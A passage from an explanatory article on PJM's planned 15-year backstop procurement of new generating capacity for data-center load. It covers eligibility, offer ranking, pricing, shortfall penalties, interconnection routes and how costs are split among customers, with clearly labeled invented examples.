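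The other condition, in the August draft, makes a plant ineligible if it already has a capacity commitment when bidding opens. This was harmless while PJM planned to finish the procurement before its December 2026 auction. But bidding is now due to open in March 2027, so the rule would exclude any new plant that sells capacity in the December auction. Its developer would have given up a chance at 15 years of income for one year at no more than $337.83. PJM Inside Lines lists no change to this rule among the October amendments, though PJM could still make one.

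### What does a developer have to prove?

PJM and CRA first check whether each project could plausibly open on time. The check is pass/fail, and a good result on one test does not make up for a bad one on another.

| Subject | What PJM accepts | What PJM rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule | PJM's own study report or one by an independent engineer, depending on how far PJM has studied the project | Dates that conflict with the plans for permits, equipment or financing |
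| Site | Signed leases, purchases, options or easements for the whole site | Letters of intent |
| Financing | A plan, with evidence of active talks such as a lender's proposal | Preliminary discussions alone |
| Permits | The status of every permit and a credible path to obtaining it | An incomplete plan |
| Equipment | A schedule of orders and deliveries, with proof of anything already ordered | Letters of intent with suppliers |
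| Experience | One comparable project completed in the last ten years, or five for storage | No such project by the developer, an affiliate or its builder |
| Gas supply | The pipeline's notice or attestation that it will expand enough | A nonbinding reservation without that attestation |

In April PJM wanted documents showing that the developer had already procured its major equipment, but the August draft appears to accept a schedule with expected order dates. The easier test helps independent developers, who often cannot afford to reserve a turbine before they have a buyer. But it also gives PJM less information about whether a project will be late, since turbines and transformers are among the main causes of delay.

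PJM does not require projects to have their permits already. If it did, very few would qualify, judging by the spring survey, in which 7% of supply projects had all their permits.

In October PJM relaxed two other requirements. It would ask for proof of site control only from projects it is not already studying. It would also let developers correct some mistakes after bidding closes, whereas the August draft gave them at most five days to make corrections and allowed none after the deadline.

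### Which offers win?

PJM ranks the surviving offers by the first delivery year in which they would supply capacity, and ranks offers for the same year by price. In April it had planned to rank on price alone. It had considered a combined score for price, opening date, accreditation and contract length, but dropped the idea because choosing the weights would have been subjective. By June it had put the opening date first, reasoning that capacity available closer to 2028 would help short-term reliability most.

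A seller names a separate price for each delivery year through 2042/43, so PJM has to turn each list of prices into a single figure. It uses the levelized cost, which is the present value of all the payments divided by the present value of all the megawatts. PJM discounts at 9.5% a year, so money due later counts for less.

An offer of $400 every year has a levelized cost of $400. If a seller instead offers a plant starting in June 2029 at $300 for the first seven years and $500 for the last seven, the simple average is still $400, but the levelized cost is only about $369. Among plants opening in the same year, a seller can therefore improve its rank by moving income into the 2030s and 2040s. Its lender may object, since loan repayments begin at the start.

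The following offers are invented. Suppose PJM's target is 1,000 MW.

| Project | First delivery year | Accredited capacity | Levelized cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear uprate | 2029/30 | 150 MW | $380 |
| Battery | 2029/30 | 200 MW | $620 |
| Gas turbine | 2030/31 | 250 MW | $520 |
| Combined-cycle gas plant A | 2031/32 | 400 MW | $450 |
| Combined-cycle gas plant B | 2032/33 | 400 MW | $350 |

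PJM selects the uprate first, then the battery, the turbine and plant A. Together, the four reach 1,000 MW. Plant B is the cheapest but isn't selected because it opens last. The $555 limit applies to the average price of the selected offers, which is $491, so PJM can accept the battery's $620 offer.

If PJM ranked the same offers on price alone, it would start with plant B, the uprate and plant A. Those would supply 950 MW at an average of about $397 per megawatt-day, but only 150 MW would be running before June 2031, compared with 600 MW under the current rule. In this example, PJM pays about $94 more per megawatt-day to get supply sooner.

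The ranking favors projects that developers can build quickly. Batteries should have a competitive edge, according to Energy-Storage.news' *PJM targets data centre demand with 6GW backstop auction*. Uprates should do well too. Large gas plants may have to compete for what is left, even though the plan began with a White House request for big plants that can run around the clock.

PJM buys each project whole or not at all. In June it said it would rather end up below the target than above it, but the August draft lets it exceed the target if that costs less. The difference matters more as the target shrinks. With a target of 630 MW and 400 MW already selected, PJM would end up 370 MW over if it bought a 600 MW plant and 230 MW short if it didn't.

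### How much does each seller earn?

Each winner receives the price it offered, an arrangement called "pay as bid". PJM argued that paying everyone a single price is useful mainly as a signal to future investors, and that this signal matters less for a one-time purchase.

PJM had not chosen a price limit in April. In May it proposed two standard deviations above the average offer, a limit sellers could have raised by all bidding more. In June it chose $555 and applied it to every offer. In July PJM's board applied it to the average instead, to give sellers more flexibility. The $555 figure is the top of PJM's demand curve for 2028/29 with the price cap removed, which is why it nearly equals the $554.72 in PJM's rerun of the July auction without a cap.

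PJM does not plan to check offers for market power. It argues that one seller's high offer cannot raise what other sellers are paid when each receives only the price it offered. It also points out that participation is voluntary, so a seller could leave if PJM reduced its offer.

Both points are true, but they don't show that prices will be competitive. PJM expects sellers to bid the highest price they think they can get, not what their projects cost. Ranking by opening date also weakens competition, because a battery that can open in 2029 competes on price only with other projects that can open that year. If there are few of them, its owner can ask for a lot. The limit on the average price restrains total spending, but cheap offers from some sellers leave room for an expensive one from another.

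To see how the payments work, take PJM's own example of a seller that has committed 100 MW at $400 per megawatt-day. The seller must offer that capacity in every later capacity auction at a price of zero, so that it will almost certainly sell. PJM then settles the difference between the auction price and the promised $400:

| Auction price | Seller earns in the auction | Settlement with PJM | Total per day |
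|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | $30,000 | Receives $10,000 | $40,000 |
| $500 | $50,000 | Pays $10,000 | $40,000 |

This is a contract for differences, like the private one described earlier between a data center and a plant owner. Here, the load-serving entities that share the backstop's cost are on the other side. They pay the extra $10,000 when the auction price is low and get $10,000 back when it is high.

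PJM also considered removing the new plants and their data centers from the capacity auction. It expected costs to be about the same, and it did not want to start separating large loads from other customers.

The commitment covers only capacity, so the owner's income from selling electricity remains uncertain. PJM acknowledged that a contract covering everything a plant sells would give investors more certainty. But it did not want to guarantee the owner's income, because the owner would then have less reason to run the plant well when power is scarce and expensive.

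### What if the plant opens late?

The seller pays a shortfall charge of 20% of its own price for every day the plant is late. For 100 MW at $400 per MW-day, that comes to $8,000 a day, or $2.92 million a year. After three years PJM stops charging and cancels the rest of the commitment, so the seller can owe at most $8.76 million.

Before PJM will consider an offer, the seller must post collateral equal to three years of shortfall charges, in cash or as a letter of credit from a highly rated bank. PJM returns the collateral to sellers that don't win, and to winners after the plant opens and PJM has reviewed the plant's first year.

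PJM bases both amounts on the price in the first three delivery years, so the plant that asks $300 at first and $500 later would post only $6.57 million for 100 MW. This gives sellers another reason to defer income if their lenders allow it.

The seller may also owe the ordinary auction's penalty. According to examples PJM gave in August, a seller that fails to deliver capacity it sold in the auction pays back 120% of the auction price. If the owner of the 100 MW plant had sold its capacity at $300, failed to open the plant, and bought no replacement, it would lose the $30,000 daily payment and pay another $6,000 a day. With the shortfall charge, its net payment would be $14,000 a day. The owner can avoid the auction penalty if PJM excuses it from offering a plant that will not be ready.

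A seller does not pay the shortfall charge if grid upgrades alone caused the delay and the seller can show that the plant works. This seems fair because the seller does not control when utilities finish those upgrades.

Under the April version, PJM would have imposed the 20% shortfall charge only while its connect-and-manage plan for curtailing data centers was in force. PJM dropped that condition in June. FERC rejected the curtailment plan in October, so the April version might have left PJM with no shortfall charge.

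Even so, the penalty is modest. The maximum shortfall charge is 4% of the commitment's value, which is $219 million over 15 years. If turbine prices jump after a developer wins, the developer might reasonably pay the charge and abandon the project. It would also lose what it had spent on land, permits and deposits, which may deter it more than the charge. A much larger penalty would make sellers more reliable, but it would require more collateral and drive away the smaller developers that need PJM's commitment most.

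### Where does the $20 billion figure come from?

When PJM filed the plan in July, the Natural Resources Defense Council said PJM would pay up to $20 billion for new power plants, Utility Dive reported. The full July shortfall, bought at the full average price for the full term, gives nearly the same number:

6,831 MW × $555 × 365 days × 15 years ≈ $20.8 billion

The actual cost would almost certainly be lower. PJM would announce the winners in May 2027, and few new plants will be ready to start in June 2028. A plant that opens in June 2032 has only 11 years left before the term ends. If every plant opened then, the total would be about $15.2 billion.

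The $20.8 billion also includes what sellers would earn in the ordinary capacity auction. If the auction price stayed at $325 per megawatt-day, the settlement would add $230, or about $8.6 billion over 15 years. If the price fell to $175, the settlement would add $14.2 billion. If it rose above $555, the sellers would owe money back.

The bill could exceed $20.8 billion because PJM applies the $555 limit to levelized cost, which gives less weight to later payments. If every seller raised its price over time in the same proportions as the plant that goes from $300 to $500, the offers could have an unweighted average of about $601 and still meet the limit. That would add about 8% to the bill.

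The size of the purchase matters far more than any of this. Howland reported that Jefferies analysts think the target could fall to 630 MW, in which case the same calculation gives $1.9 billion, or about $128 million a year. The July auction bought 138 gigawatts for $16.4 billion, according to EUCI's *Facing Economic Capacity and Regulatory Pressures PJM Offers New Policies*, and that covered only one year.

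### How does this differ from the capacity auction?

| | Capacity auction | Central procurement |
|---|---|---|
| How often | Every year | Once |
| Length of commitment | One year | Up to 15 years, ending in May 2043 |
| Price | The same for all sellers, unless a zone is short of supply | Each seller's own offer |
| Price limit | $325 in July 2026, $337.83 in the next auction | An average of $555 across the selected offers |
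| Who may sell | Existing and new supply; most existing plants must take part | New supply only |
| Order of selection | Cheapest first | Earliest first, then cheapest |
| Who is charged | Load-serving entities across the region | Load-serving entities in areas where large load is growing |
| Penalty if a plant does not open | 120% of the auction price, which cancels the payment and takes 20% more | No payment, and 20% of the seller's own price for up to three years |
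| Replacing a late plant with other capacity | Allowed | Not allowed |

The auction selects the cheapest supply that can meet next year's need, and PJM can correct a mistake a year later. In the central procurement, PJM commits customers to a set of plants before it knows what the alternatives will cost in the 2030s.

It also cannot know what the auction itself will pay. The current price limits end with the 2029/30 delivery year, and 13 of the 15 years in the backstop's term come after that.

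### Should PJM choose power plants for 15 years?

PJM's board argues that voluntary subscriptions would not reliably cover the shortfall. A long commitment also addresses the auction's main weakness, that a developer cannot easily finance a plant on one year of income.

Cost is another argument in PJM's favor. Even if PJM bought the full 6,831 MW at $555, the new plants would receive about $573 million a year more than they would at the auction's $325. When PJM reran the July auction without a price cap, total cost rose by $13.3 billion for one year, because existing plants received the higher price too. A lasting high price would attract some new plants that the rerun left out, but they seem unlikely to make up for all of a more than twentyfold difference in cost.

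One argument against these purchases is that PJM knows little about future technology and construction costs. If technology improves or gas plants become cheaper to build after 2027, customers will still owe the old prices.

PJM also ignores location when it selects plants. For its yearly auction, it calculates how much power each zone needs and can import, but it does not make those calculations 15 years ahead. It could therefore buy a plant in one corner of the region to serve data centers in another. PJM warned in its June paper that if the new plants don't meet an area's needs, the large loads there could face a higher risk of local power cuts. A data center company concerned about that risk would do better to sign its own contract with a nearby plant.

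Other investors may object that the new plants will depress the auction price. Because their owners must offer at zero, the plants add supply to the auction however low the price falls. This makes little difference while the region is short of supply and the price is at the cap. If slower data center growth creates a surplus, that surplus will cut the income of every plant without a commitment and discourage the next round of private investment.

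### Who takes the loss if the forecast is wrong?

If PJM lowers a plant's accreditation, the seller bears the loss. In August PJM (2026) told sellers to offer the accredited capacity they expect to have in each delivery year. If PJM's new ratings reduce the 100 MW plant to 90 MW before an auction, the owner sells 90 MW and earns $36,000 a day instead of $40,000. If the cut comes after the owner has sold all 100 MW at $300, the owner also pays the auction's penalty on the missing 10 MW, and its income falls to $35,400 a day.

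PJM justifies this by saying that customers should pay for the reliability they actually receive, and that sellers can price in the risk. But a plant's rating depends heavily on things its owner doesn't control, such as when the region's demand peaks and what other plants exist. A cautious seller will charge for 15 years of that uncertainty, so customers will pay for some of the risk anyway.

Sellers with enough grid rights may offer up to 120% of the capacity implied by the highest projected rating for their type of plant. At a rating of 75%, a 500 MW gas plant would normally count for 375 MW, but its owner could offer 450 MW. Once the plant is running, the owner isn't paid for the missing 75 MW but owes no shortfall charge on it. Offering the extra capacity therefore costs the seller little, though it has to post more collateral and would pay a higher charge if the plant opened late.

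Letting sellers offer more megawatts than they can deliver could be more expensive for the region. PJM counts the offered megawatts toward its target, so if every seller offered 20% more than it could deliver, a purchase of 6,831 MW would yield only about 5,690 MW. That is an extreme case, but a lower cap would reduce the shortfall while still letting sellers plan for modest improvements.

If the demand never appears, the customers' side bears the loss, because PJM owes the seller its price whether or not any data center opens. Ascend Analytics' *Key Implications of PJM’s Newly Released Proposal for its Backstop Procurement Process* predicted in April that forecasts might become more cautious once commitments carried real costs. More cautious forecasts before the purchase would reduce this risk but not remove it, because a data center could open and then close in 2035.

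Under PJM's June paper, the local distributor could then assign the departed data center's share of the costs to another load-serving entity. If it did not, PJM would divide that share among the other companies in the area that were already paying for large loads. Where the distributor had never assigned the costs to particular large loads, PJM would spread them over the load of all customers in the area, including households.

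## Does a chosen power plant still have to wait in the interconnection queue?

Yes, a plant needs an interconnection agreement whether PJM selects it or a data center company signs a contract with it, and PJM has created no special track for either. PJM wrote in July that any plant it selects must go through the standard process. But developers don't have to finish that process before they bid, so some will have to name a price before they know what their connection will cost.

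### Why a plant needs capacity rights

A new plant helps in a shortage only if the grid can carry its power to customers. PJM therefore models the grid with the plant running and looks for lines or equipment that would overload. The developer has to pay for the improvements, known as network upgrades, that PJM finds necessary.

The interconnection agreement sets out these upgrades and the plant's capacity interconnection rights, measured in megawatts. These rights let the owner feed power into the grid at a particular point as a capacity resource, according to FERC's *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions* (January 29, 2026).

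A plant without these rights may be able to sell energy, but its owner cannot sell capacity. The owner therefore could not meet a backstop commitment, which requires it to offer capacity in every later auction. A data center company could still buy the plant's energy, but PJM would have no new capacity to subtract from the amount it buys itself.

### From application to agreement

PJM now studies proposed plants in groups, called cycles. A cycle works roughly as follows:

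1. Developers apply during a fixed window. They submit technical information, a deposit and proof that they control the site.
2. PJM screens the applications and publishes its models of the grid, so that developers can estimate what their projects might require. Developers who withdraw before the studies begin get their readiness deposits back.
3. PJM studies the remaining projects together in three phases and divides the cost of the upgrades among them. At three decision points, each developer either meets further requirements or withdraws.
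4. PJM negotiates final agreements with the developers who are left. The standard agreement sets construction milestones, which a developer can extend by one year for any reason.

A developer's costs can change during the studies even if its own project stays the same. Suppose three plants split the cost of a $90 million upgrade equally. If one developer withdraws and the other two plants still need the upgrade, each remaining share rises from $30 million to $45 million. If they no longer need the upgrade, their developers don't have to pay for it.

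Under the older system, PJM studied projects one at a time in the order they arrived. When a developer dropped out, PJM might have to repeat its studies of the projects behind it. The system also encouraged speculative requests, according to pv magazine's *More than 67 GW storage, 14 GW solar seek interconnection* (2026), because an early place was valuable even for a project that might never be built.

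PJM began moving to cycles in July 2023. It told FERC in April that developers had asked to connect 324 gigawatts since 2020 and had withdrawn 217 of them, and that only 23 were in service.

PJM designed the new process to take one to two years. In June, the trade group Advanced Energy United had seen no evidence yet that grid operators were processing requests faster, according to *Grid operators making ‘significant progress’ on generator interconnection reform* (Howland, 2026). It was too early to judge PJM's regular cycles, because the first had not reached its study phases.

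### What is in Cycle 1?

The first regular cycle, Cycle 1, had drawn 811 applications totaling 220 gigawatts of nameplate capacity when its window closed on April 27 (PJM, 2026). PJM accepted 715 of them. When Phase 1 began on September 28, 617 projects remained, according to PJM Inside Lines' *Over 600 Projects Enter Phase 1 of PJM’s New Interconnection Process* (2026).

| Technology | Projects in Phase 1 | Nameplate capacity |
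|---|---|---|
| Natural gas | 124 | 81.1 GW |
| Storage | 265 | 50.1 GW |
| Nuclear | 25 | 17.6 GW |
| Solar | 101 | 9.4 GW |
| Solar with storage | 29 | 6.0 GW |
| Wind | 58 | 3.5 GW |
| Hydro and other | 15 | 0.9 GW |
| Total | 617 | 168.6 GW |

Most of this capacity will probably never operate, judging by the older queue. But even a tenth of the gas capacity would add about 8 gigawatts of nameplate capacity, or roughly 5 to 6 gigawatts of accredited capacity. That would cover most of the July shortfall of 6,831 MW, though several years late.

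PJM expects to sign agreements for Cycle 1 in 2028, according to its *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle* (2026). A developer who applied in April 2026 will therefore wait at least 20 months. That leaves little time for a typical gas project, which takes about 44 months. If its developer waited for the agreement before starting, the agreement would have to be signed by October 2028 to meet the plan's June 2032 deadline.

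A project that missed Cycle 1 is in a worse position. Oklo, a nuclear power company, proposed a 750 MW project in Virginia that combines several technologies, and asked FERC to put it back into the current cycle, saying it would otherwise lose at least 18 months. FERC refused in September (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects Oklo complaint seeking to reinstate project*).

If other projects that missed Cycle 1 lose the same amount of time, their developers will get agreements between mid-2029 and mid-2030 at the earliest, leaving only two to three years before the deadline. A battery might be ready in time, but a gas plant's developer would have to order equipment and begin work without knowing the final terms of the plant's connection.

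### The expedited track

FERC approved a faster track for large projects on June 9, and PJM opened it on July 31. PJM will accept up to ten projects in 2026 and up to ten more in 2027, then close the track. It expects developers to have agreements about 10 months after they apply.

FERC's *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions* (2026), issued on June 9, sets these conditions:

- The project must provide at least 250 MW of accredited capacity. It can be a new plant or an increase in an existing plant's output.
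- It must start operating within 36 months of the application. An independent engineer has to verify the construction schedule.
- A state siting authority must commit to considering the site quickly. The governor can make this commitment if no other state body is able to. The state does not have to promise approval.
- The developer must control the whole site when it applies.
- The developer must pay a $500,000 study deposit and a further $15,000 per megawatt. PJM returns the second deposit only when the plant starts operating.
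- The developer must pay for all the upgrades its project needs and give up the usual right to a one-year extension.

To meet the size requirement at PJM's current ratings, a combined-cycle gas plant needs about 333 MW of nameplate capacity, while a solar farm would need nearly 3,600 MW. Developers can combine solar, wind and batteries at one connection point to qualify, but several states and environmental groups objected that the rule excludes most renewable projects. FERC replied that PJM could reasonably concentrate on projects that would substantially reduce the shortage.

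The 36-month limit may be harder to meet. Public Service Enterprise Group told FERC that if the agreement takes 10 months, developers have only about two years to get permits and build, which it considered unreasonable for many gas plants. Oklo said the limit would rule out new nuclear plants. FERC answered that such projects could use the regular cycle.

The first projects suggest these objections had some merit. PJM had accepted three by October 8, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Accepts First Expedited Interconnection Track Projects* (2026). Two are batteries of 860 MW and 800 MW, proposed by a company in the energy group Engie. The third would add 455 MW to an existing gas plant in Pennsylvania. All three should open in mid-2029, but none is a new gas plant.

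A plant paired with a data center can use the expedited track if it meets the conditions and a place is available. In the invented example of a 600 MW data center, Plant A would provide 375 MW of accredited capacity in June 2030, and its developer could qualify by applying in the second half of 2027. Plant B, at 190 MW, would be too small to qualify. A developer whose project is already in a regular cycle can also apply, and has to withdraw the project from that cycle only if PJM accepts it for the expedited track.

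A contract with a data center doesn't give a project priority in the queue. It might help indirectly, because a developer with a buyer can more easily risk the deposits, and a state that wants the data center has a reason to support the plant.

### Taking over a retiring plant's rights

When a power plant closes, its owner can transfer its capacity rights to a new plant. The transfer used to require a place in the regular queue. In January FERC approved a separate process, in which PJM expects to spend about 60 days reviewing an application and 180 days studying it.

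The new plant can use any fuel, but it must connect at the same substation and voltage as the old one and cannot exceed the old plant's maximum output. The developer has to apply no later than one year after the old plant closes. FERC rejected an earlier version in August 2025 because it would have let developers postpone their opening dates indefinitely while holding rights that others could have used. Under the approved version, PJM can postpone a project's opening date by at most three years, and only for delays the developer did not cause and could not have fixed.

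This route suits a data center company that can find a developer with an old plant site. The grid there has already carried a similar amount of power, so the new plant may need fewer upgrades. The main limitation is the number of suitable sites.

A plant with transferred rights can qualify for PJM's central procurement only if the old plant meets the April 10 cutoff for closures. If the old plant has not yet closed, it also must not have a capacity commitment for 2028/29. Otherwise PJM could pay for a replacement while still counting on the plant it replaces.

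PJM said in July that selected plants must use the standard cycle, which seems to conflict with its acceptance of transferred rights. PJM probably meant only that winning a commitment gives a plant no special treatment, so a developer could still use a faster route that is open to everyone.

### Sharing an existing connection

A developer can also add a battery or another generator that uses the spare capacity of an existing plant's grid connection. For example, a battery beside a solar farm can send power to the grid after sunset, when the panels aren't using the connection. PJM calls this surplus interconnection service.

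Surplus interconnection service has produced limited results in PJM. *PJM eyes option to jumpstart surplus interconnection pathway* (Howland, 2026) reports that two other grid operators are studying such projects, mostly batteries, with about 15 gigawatts in MISO and 14 in SPP. Observers told Howland that PJM's rules hinder projects that combine technologies. PJM won't buy this kind of supply itself, but a data center company can.

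### What if the upgrades cost more than expected?

A developer that wins the central procurement has to pay the actual cost of its network upgrades. PJM expects developers to include that cost in their bids, which are due in March 2027. How much they will know about the cost by then depends on their place in the queue.

| Project's place in the queue | Expected agreement | Likely knowledge of upgrade costs in March 2027 |
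|---|---|---|
| Transition Cycle 2, the last group from the changeover | By February 26, 2027 | Close to final |
| Cycle 1 | 2028 | Early estimates |
| Not yet in a cycle | After Cycle 1 | Little or nothing from PJM |

Postponing the central procurement has helped developers in the first group. They would originally have bid in October 2026, several months before their agreements were due. PJM now plans to complete the agreements three days before bidding opens. The group includes many of the 51 projects, totaling 11.8 gigawatts, that PJM added to it in 2025 because they could help with the shortage.

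Developers in Cycle 1 have to take a larger risk. Suppose one of them bids $450 per megawatt-day for a gas plant with 375 MW of accredited capacity, due to open in June 2031. The bid allows for $50 million of upgrades, but PJM's final figure in 2028 is $90 million. At the 9.5% discount rate PJM applies to offers, the developer would have needed to bid about $42 more per megawatt-day to recover the extra $40 million over the 12 years left in the term.

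PJM will not raise the price afterwards, so the developer must absorb the increase or abandon the plant. If the developer has spent little on the plant, abandoning it might be the better choice, because the shortfall charges could not exceed about $37 million. The region would then lack a plant that PJM had counted on since May 2027.

Developers can protect themselves by bidding higher, but then customers pay for the risk even if costs don't rise. A private contract can handle the risk better, because the data center company and the developer can agree to adjust the price when PJM issues the final figure, or to let either side withdraw if the cost passes a certain limit. This is a good reason for a Cycle 1 developer to look for a private buyer first.

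Developers on the expedited track can still face high upgrade costs. To save time, PJM postpones detailed engineering of the upgrades until after the developer has signed the agreement. The developer must post security for the full estimated cost within 30 days of receiving the study, and no other project shares the cost. Critics told FERC that high upgrade costs could drive developers out of the track. FERC called this concern speculative and noted that developers enter voluntarily, knowing the risk.

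In July, FERC also denied a waiver for a troubled $2 billion gas plant in a PJM fast-track review because an exception could harm other developers, according to Howland (2026), in *FERC denies waiver for $2B gas-fired plant in PJM’s fast-track review*.

### What if the upgrades are late?

PJM waives the shortfall charge for delays caused "solely" by network upgrades, and that word could lead to disputes. If the upgrades are a year late and the plant's own turbine is three months late, the developer might owe the charge for three months, for the whole year, or not at all, depending on how PJM applies the rule.

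Even a fully excused developer loses income, because the commitment ends in May 2043 no matter how late the plant opens. Each year of delay would cost the gas plant in the example about $62 million in capacity payments, five times that year's shortfall charge.

A cautious developer could offer a later first delivery year to allow for slow upgrades. But PJM selects the earliest plants first, so the developer might lose to a competitor with a more optimistic schedule.

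## Who pays, and what happens to other customers' bills?

A data center company that signs its own contract for a new power plant pays for the plant on the terms it negotiated. If PJM buys the plant's capacity instead, it charges the cost to the areas where demand from large electricity users is growing, and state rules determine which customers there pay. In states without such rules, households could pay part of the cost, even if the data centers never open. The yearly capacity price affects most customers' bills more than this backstop charge does.

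### Two routes for the money

A private contract affects other customers only through the capacity auction, where the data center adds demand and the plant adds supply.

When PJM buys, it owes each plant's owner the difference between the promised price and the auction price. PJM divides that cost among areas, each served by one electric distributor. The distributor tells PJM each load-serving entity's share of the obligation in megawatts. PJM bills those companies, and they recover the money from their customers. A data center may be one of those customers, but PJM has no contract with it and cannot bill it.

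The White House and the governors wanted to tie the costs more directly to new data centers. Pennsylvania's consumer advocate, in comments published in PJM's *Stakeholder Feedback on Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026), read their January principles as putting all the costs on load-serving entities with new data centers that had neither bought new capacity nor agreed to curtailment. PJM's board, by contrast, told staff in January to consider charging utilities and other load-serving entities that were short of power because of load growth in their service areas, Utility Dive reported.

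The two approaches differ when a company operates in a growing area but serves no data centers. The Joint Consumer Advocates, a group of state offices that represent utility customers, pointed out that PJM would bill such a company anyway. PJM answered that states would sort out the assignment. The advocates replied that it was unclear what a state could do with the bill if the company had no data center to pass it on to.

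### How the rule changed from April to October

In April PJM planned to charge distributors in proportion to their shares of the target. Each distributor would set its own share, so one that asked for 1,000 MW of a 10,000 MW target would pay 10% of the cost. If its data centers were not built, it could transfer the obligation to another distributor. That would have worked if growth had moved from one area to another, but few distributors would have wanted to take on more if companies were canceling data centers across the region.

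By July PJM had changed the plan so that load-serving entities would get the bill and distributors would no longer set the target. PJM would base each area's share on the growth in load between summer 2026 and summer 2028 in its 2026 forecast. The shares would stay fixed for all 15 years. If a distributor did not assign its area's obligation to anyone, PJM would spread the cost over all customers in the area according to their use at peak times.

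The October filing changes the start and end points PJM uses to measure growth. According to PJM Inside Lines, PJM would now measure from the actual peak in summer 2026 to the large load expected in the 2028/29 delivery year, and distributors would have to report firm growth.

The new starting point matters when the forecast for 2026 was wrong. Suppose PJM expected a data center to draw 300 MW in summer 2026, but it drew only 100 MW. The July rule would treat the missing 200 MW as existing load, so the area would pay nothing for it. The October rule counts it as growth if the data center reaches 300 MW by 2028/29.

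The new end point should keep out speculative projects, as long as PJM defines "firm" strictly and applies the definition the same way everywhere. A distributor that reports too little growth shifts costs to other areas, so those areas have a reason to check its figures.

PJM also limited the ways areas can opt out of the procurement. The July version would have let some areas whose rates the state does not regulate opt out if they could show they had no way to charge their large loads. The October version removes this option for municipal utilities and cooperatives. Areas that opt out by cutting their peak demand would need a plan lasting at least five years.

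### An invented example

Suppose two imaginary areas, East and West, are the only ones with growing large load, and PJM buys 1,000 MW for them. PJM's 2026 forecast shows large load growing by 600 MW in East and 400 MW in West. The new plants are promised an average of $525 per megawatt-day, and the auction pays $325. Once all the plants are running, the two areas owe the $200 difference, or $73 million a year.

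East's data centers open as planned. West's never do. The result depends on which rule applies and when West's distributor learns of the cancellation.

| | PJM buys | East pays per year | West pays per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| July rule, canceled at any time | 1,000 MW | $43.8 million | $29.2 million |
| October rule, canceled before distributors report | 624 MW | $45.6 million | Nothing |
| October rule, canceled after the purchase | 1,000 MW | $43.8 million | $29.2 million |

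Under the July rule, West still pays 40% of the cost because its share is based on the old forecast. West has no new data centers to charge, so its other customers pay. If their combined peak demand is 4,000 MW, a household that draws 3 kilowatts at the peak pays about $22 a year toward this cost. The same household pays roughly $335 a year for ordinary capacity at the July auction price.

Under the October rule, West's distributor can report that it expects no firm growth. East then pays the whole cost, but PJM also recalculates the shortfall. Removing 400 MW of peak load reduces the capacity PJM needs by about 376 MW, so PJM buys 624 MW. East pays only slightly more than before, and its state can direct the charge to the data centers that caused it.

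If West's data centers are canceled after PJM has signed its commitments, the October rule probably gives the same result as the July one. PJM Inside Lines describes no later adjustment of the shares, and PJM still has to pay the plants' owners. The amendment therefore protects customers against forecasts found to be wrong by early 2027, but protects them much less if a data center is canceled in 2029.

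Data centers that open later create the opposite problem. If one opens in 2031 in an area that reported no growth for 2028/29, that area pays none of the backstop's cost, even though the new plants will by then be helping to serve the data center.

West could also receive money instead of paying a charge. If the auction price rose to $700, the plants' owners would have to pay back $175 per megawatt-day, and West's load-serving entities would receive about $25.6 million a year. A share of the backstop therefore works partly as insurance against high capacity prices, though West's customers did not choose to buy it.

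### What did FERC question in September?

FERC suspended the plan for five months, the longest the Federal Power Act allows. According to the Troutman Energy Report, FERC ordered a "paper hearing", held through written arguments, on cost allocation, the terms for transmission owners that leave PJM, and the collateral that load-serving entities must post. It also opened a proceeding under section 206 of the act, which lets FERC replace terms it finds unreasonable. But it encouraged PJM to avoid the hearing by filing a new proposal that addressed the concerns in the order. PJM filed one a month later.

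The concern was that existing customers would pay for data centers. The Department of Energy supported FERC's recommendations, saying they would prevent "unjust cost shifts onto existing customers" and make demand information more transparent. The July rule was open to criticism on both counts, because its fallback charged everyone in the area and it relied on a forecast that would be more than a year old when PJM signed the first commitments.

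The October filing addresses the first problem by using the actual 2026 peak and the firm growth figures. It does not seem to address the second, since PJM Inside Lines reports no change to how PJM bills an area whose distributor does not assign the cost to anyone.

The collateral rule was more obviously flawed because PJM wanted more collateral than the charges it would secure. In July it wanted $1.5 million for each megawatt of obligation, so East's companies would have had to post $900 million to secure charges of $43.8 million a year. That is about 20 years of charges, and the commitment lasts at most 15. The rule's purpose is sound, because if a load-serving entity fails to pay, PJM divides the unpaid amount among the others that owe backstop charges.

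Even if the average price reached its $555 limit, the charges for one megawatt would total only about $1.26 million over the full term with the auction price at $325. The collateral is larger than that, and PJM may have wanted it to cover the higher charges that would result if the auction price fell a long way. If a bank charged 2% a year for a letter of credit, the fees would add $30,000 a year per megawatt to the $73,000 in charges in the example. Load-serving entities would probably pass on the fees, and small ones might have trouble getting the credit.

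The July rule also did not automatically require the $1.5 million where a distributor had assigned the obligation to no one. PJM could instead judge each company's credit risk. Companies serving data centers would therefore have faced a stricter requirement if their distributor had assigned the costs to them.

PJM now proposes a lower uniform rate and revised payment terms, according to PJM Inside Lines. A lower rate makes it easier for companies to take part, but if one of them defaults, the others have more to cover.

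The exit terms apply when a transmission owner, a company that owns high-voltage lines, takes its territory out of PJM. Citing a 2008 FERC decision, PJM said such a company must pay for capacity PJM has already acquired for its load. In July, PJM proposed that an owner leaving with more load than backstop supply pay all its remaining obligations before leaving.

If East left just as the 15-year term began, and PJM counted the full promised price of $525, the bill for its 600 MW would be about $1.7 billion. If East had stayed and the auction price had remained at $325, its customers would have paid about $657 million over the same period, because the auction would have covered the rest. A transmission owner might also have no ready way to collect the money, because it may not buy power for retail customers.

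The October version makes load-serving entities responsible instead. One that leaves PJM keeps paying its charges for the rest of the term. This keeps the cost with the companies that were already paying it and appears to avoid the lump sum, but PJM would have to collect for years from companies that no longer trade in its markets.

The consulting firm ICF thinks the revised plan reduces risks for utilities, Howland reported on November 3. That seems right, since the new version requires less collateral and no longer holds an area to an outdated forecast. It is less clear whether the plan reduces risks for households.

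The consumer advocates' main objections to the July filing went beyond the three subjects FERC selected. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel, the state's advocate for residential customers, said in *OPC asks federal regulators to reject PJM 'backstop' procurement* that PJM had not shown the procurement was needed. It preferred a subscription, in which the utilities and suppliers that serve data centers would decide how much to buy and carry all the financial obligations. It also suggested speeding up PJM's plan for curtailing data centers, which FERC has since rejected.

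The advocates also objected to the $555 limit. PJM took that figure from the curve it uses to buy capacity for one year, but a developer with 15 years of guaranteed income can borrow more cheaply and should need less. This is a good argument for a lower limit, though the October filing left it unchanged.

### Why the states decide who pays

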